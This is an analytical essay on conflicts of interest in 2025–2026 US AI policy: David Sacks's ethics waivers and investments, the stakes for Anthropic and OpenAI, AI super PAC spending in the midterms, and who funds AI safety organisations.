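If Sacks would call a bill bad for startups whether or not it was, his opinion is not evidence either way, and anyone who wants to know whether he is right has to read the bill. His remark that Anthropic's Mythos model was "at the level of a cyber weapon" is more informative, because it weakens his own case and he had little reason to say it unless he believed it.

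### Sacks's investments and waivers

American officials can commit a crime by working on matters that affect their own finances, unless they first get a waiver. Whoever appointed the official can grant one after deciding that the interest is small enough that it probably won't affect the official's work. Sacks received one waiver for crypto and another for AI.

The crypto waiver, dated 5 March 2025, covers "particular matters of general applicability concerning the digital asset industry", according to The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar*. Sacks could therefore work on policy for the whole industry, but the quoted wording does not cover a contract or an investigation involving a single company.

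Sacks and Craft had already sold more than $200 million in crypto holdings, at least $85 million of it his own, according to Weiss (2025) in *U.S. crypto czar’s $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood*. Sacks also sold his holdings in Amazon, Meta and Musk's xAI, according to an NPR story on Michigan Public's website (2025). Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors, so selling those shares also ended his indirect stake in the company he attacks most.

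Sacks kept many more investments. In *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (November 2025), The New York Times counted 708 technology investments, 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. The waivers described his remaining investments as "not so substantial" as to influence his government service.

Outsiders cannot easily check that judgement. The New York Times found that his public filings omitted the value of his remaining AI and crypto stakes and the dates he sold the others, so it could not tell whether he had profited from his government work. Ethics officials may compare a holding with the person's total wealth, but the public knew neither figure for Sacks. A letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website similarly complained that the White House had not published the disclosure form behind the crypto waiver. Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert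 at Washington University in St. Louis, told NPR that these were "sham ethics waivers" that lacked rigorous, objective analysis.

As a special government employee, Sacks was supposed to work no more than 130 days in a year. In September 2025, Senator Warren's office (2025) published a letter asking him how many days he had worked.

The White House said that Sacks had addressed his potential conflicts and called his insights "an invaluable asset". Sacks dismissed the Times investigation as a hit job by liberal media. He spent the day it appeared resharing complaints about the newspaper from powerful friends, according to SFGate's *NYT piece on SF tech mogul provokes wave of anger*. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which Sacks accuses of profiting from regulation, wrote that he was grateful to have Sacks in the job.

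Investors in software startups generally benefit from cheap models, plentiful open weights and few rules on how companies use AI, and Sacks argues for all three. His investments give him a strong reason to oppose a law like Colorado's original AI Act, which would have applied to very small companies. They give him less reason to oppose SB 53, because few of the companies he has invested in are likely to train a model above 10²⁶ FLOP. His financial interest therefore explains his general dislike of AI rules better than it explains his campaign against frontier safety laws, unless, as he says, he expects those laws to spread to smaller companies.

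The 2025 filings do not cover anything Sacks has bought or sold since he stepped down as czar in March 2026. He still co-chairs the president's science council, where fellow members such as Jensen Huang and Marc Andreessen also have a great deal to gain or lose from AI policy.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have at stake

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were each worth close to $1 trillion and moving towards a stock market listing. At that valuation, a rule that changes a company's value by 1% gains or loses its shareholders about $10 billion, which is 2,000 times the $5 million a year assumed earlier for compliance. Investors therefore have little reason to care about the cost of audits and paperwork, and much more reason to care whether an official can halt a model, how long a company must wait before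 using one, and who pays after a disaster.

Safety regulation could help or hurt Anthropic and OpenAI financially. If testing rules kept strong open-weight models off the market, both companies could charge more. A halt of a few weeks would cost them billions and might frighten customers who had built their businesses on Claude or ChatGPT.

Karpf thinks Amodei's concern about AI is genuine but "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", because Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public". While calling for a slowdown, Anthropic was preparing to tell investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf also argues that every part of Amodei's plan benefits Anthropic. That is too strong, because a compulsory wait before using new models would delay the products that are supposed to reach this market. But Anthropic is in the lead, so a slowdown that binds all its rivals would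 hurt it less than it would hurt a company trying to catch up.

When a company sells shares to the public, securities law punishes it for misleading investors, including by leaving out serious risks. Its lawyers therefore fill the prospectus with everything that might go wrong, so a warning there is weak evidence that the company sincerely fears the risk. The same law makes it more dangerous for executives to reassure the public about a risk that their own researchers take seriously.

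Direct lobbying costs little compared with these stakes. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024 and Anthropic $720,000, both far more than the year before. In 2026, people at or close to these companies spent many times those amounts on elections.

### Who paid for the 2026 campaigns

Most of that money went through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Super PACs must name their donors to the Federal Election Commission, but some non-profit groups that work alongside them don't have to, which is why critics call those groups' funds "dark money".

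Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single federal framework that overrides state laws. Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. The table's figures come from Anthropic's announcements and from *Leading the Future* and *Public First*, both published by Citation Needed, a newsletter by the writer Molly White. Citation Needed takes most of its figures from official filings. The Public First totals predate the final reports.

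| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main named donors | Andreessen Horowitz, $50 million; Greg and Anna Brockman, $25 million | Anthropic employees, $3.2 million |
| Donations the super PACs reported | $80.8 million | $12.9 million |
| Spending on federal races | $37.6 million in 50 races | $23.3 million in 14 races |
| Largest single race | $8.2 million against Alex Bores | $13.2 million for Alex Bores |
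| Affiliated non-profit | Build American AI, donors undisclosed | Public First Action, $40 million from Anthropic, most other donors undisclosed |

Andreessen Horowitz and the Brockmans gave Leading the Future about 93% of its reported money. The committee's filing for the first three months of 2026, *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), lists one contribution and no small donations. The contribution was $25 million from Andreessen Horowitz's management company, credited equally to Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz.

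These donors pose a problem for Sacks's argument. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the network's backers as OpenAI president Greg Brockman and the company's investors. If strict safety rules would protect OpenAI from competition, these backers have spent $75 million against a policy that would help the company. They may know something about the rules that Sacks doesn't, or they may value freedom from regulation more than protection from startups. Either way, their spending doesn't fit the claim that OpenAI and Anthropic are working together for regulation, though Anthropic could still be seeking such protection alone.

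Leading the Future also shows why official filings are better evidence than announcements. In April it said it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). That is about $60 million more than its super PACs reported for the entire election. Some of the difference may have gone to Build American AI, and some was probably money that donors had only promised. In the autumn Brockman told OpenAI's staff he had no plans to give a second $25 million, calling the matter "so much of a distraction", according to Stan's *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (2026).

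### What Anthropic's donations can and cannot pay for

Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action in February 2026. In July, Anthropic (2026) announced another $20 million and said that neither gift could be used to influence an election. The money is for public education and policy work, such as arguing for testing frontier models and for tighter export controls on chips.

That restriction is real, but a restricted gift can free a group's other money for elections. Suppose a group has $30 million it can spend on anything and plans to spend $10 million of it on policy advertising. A restricted gift of $10 million would pay for the advertising and leave the group's own $10 million available for elections. Anthropic's gifts may therefore have helped Public First's candidates even if every dollar went where the company said.

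Public First Action had other large backers besides Anthropic. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports that the group said in June, before Anthropic's second gift, that it had raised more than $80 million. If that gift, made in July, came on top of the earlier sum, Anthropic has supplied at most about 40% of the total. The public doesn't know who gave most of the rest.

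Anthropic's staff spent their own money on elections. Amodei gave $1 million to the Public First super PAC, and the researchers Peter Lofgren, Shauna Kravec and Jan Leike gave about $1.9 million between them. Anthropic's employees supplied almost two-thirds of the super PAC's total receipts by the end of September, which Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) lists as $4.91 million. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that in the second quarter the super PAC transferred $3.3 million to its Democratic affiliate, which was spending heavily on Bores.

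In April, the company also set up AnthroPAC, which can give directly to candidates of both parties. Employees fund it voluntarily, and the law limits each of them to $5,000 a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026). Many of these employees probably own Anthropic shares, so their donations could reflect their fears about AI, their financial interests, or both.

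### What the money bought

Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act, ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in New York City in June. According to Sledge, the two networks spent $21.3 million on his race, or 42% of the $50.7 million they spent on all primaries. Bores lost, but the result was in a sense also a defeat for Leading the Future, because the winner, Micah Lasher, had campaigned on AI safety too. The network may still have frightened other legislators with the prospect of having $8 million spent against them.

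After that both networks became more cautious. By late October they had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general election races. The largest sum, $5.2 million from Leading the Future, supported Darline Graham, a Republican who lost the South Carolina Senate race in November to a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reported Fortune's finding that in the closest races, most of the Republicans backed by either network lost. All AI super PACs together spent $79 million on 68 seats in Congress. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

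A super PAC can report a high success rate by supporting candidates who were going to win anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) examines the record of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network on which Leading the Future modelled itself. Fairshake advertised a success rate of about 92%. It won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones, and about half of its $154.5 million went to candidates who lost. Leading the Future also spent mostly on safe seats in the general election, so its record there is a poor measure of its influence.

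On the same day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. Sacks had blamed public distrust of AI on effective altruist donors. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that tracks money in politics, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people hated the data centres and AI systems "that no one asked for". He also mentioned fears about jobs and human extinction, so warnings about these risks probably had some effect, but people can object to a data centre near their homes without being influenced by donors.

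### Who funds the safety organisations

Sacks's allies treat the safety groups as part of Anthropic's strategy, and some of the financial ties are close. The largest funder of work on AI risk has been Dustin Moskovitz's grant-maker, Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Moskovitz was also one of Anthropic's first investors. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021 and is the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports similar safety groups.

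These ties may grow. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. If Anthropic's shares do well, a lot of that money could go to organisations that test its models or lobby for the laws it wants. A group that hopes for such a grant has a reason to soften its criticism of Anthropic, even if nobody at the company asks it to.

However, the funding cannot have begun as a way to protect Anthropic, because it started before the company existed. Open Philanthropy was already paying for research on AI risk in the mid-2010s, and in 2017 it gave $30 million to OpenAI, then a non-profit.

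The organisations deny that they serve a company's interests, and their recent conduct supports this. Encode's lawyer attacked Anthropic's draft bill more angrily than Sacks did, and METR publicly criticised Anthropic's risk report. A group seeking money from Anthropic's shareholders would have little reason to do either. The organisations could still share their funders' general belief that AI is dangerous, and funders who believe this will tend to choose groups that agree. This selection can make a view look more widely held than it is, but it doesn't make the view wrong. The same applies to the groups that Andreessen Horowitz funds.

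Secrecy is a fairer complaint. Transformer calculated in *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* that at least $5.5 million of the money Public First Action had passed to its super PACs came from anonymous donors rather than from Anthropic. Public First Action declined to discuss the donors, as a matter of policy. Voters who saw its advertisements could not find out whether those donors owned shares in Anthropic. They could find out just as little about the donors to Build American AI.
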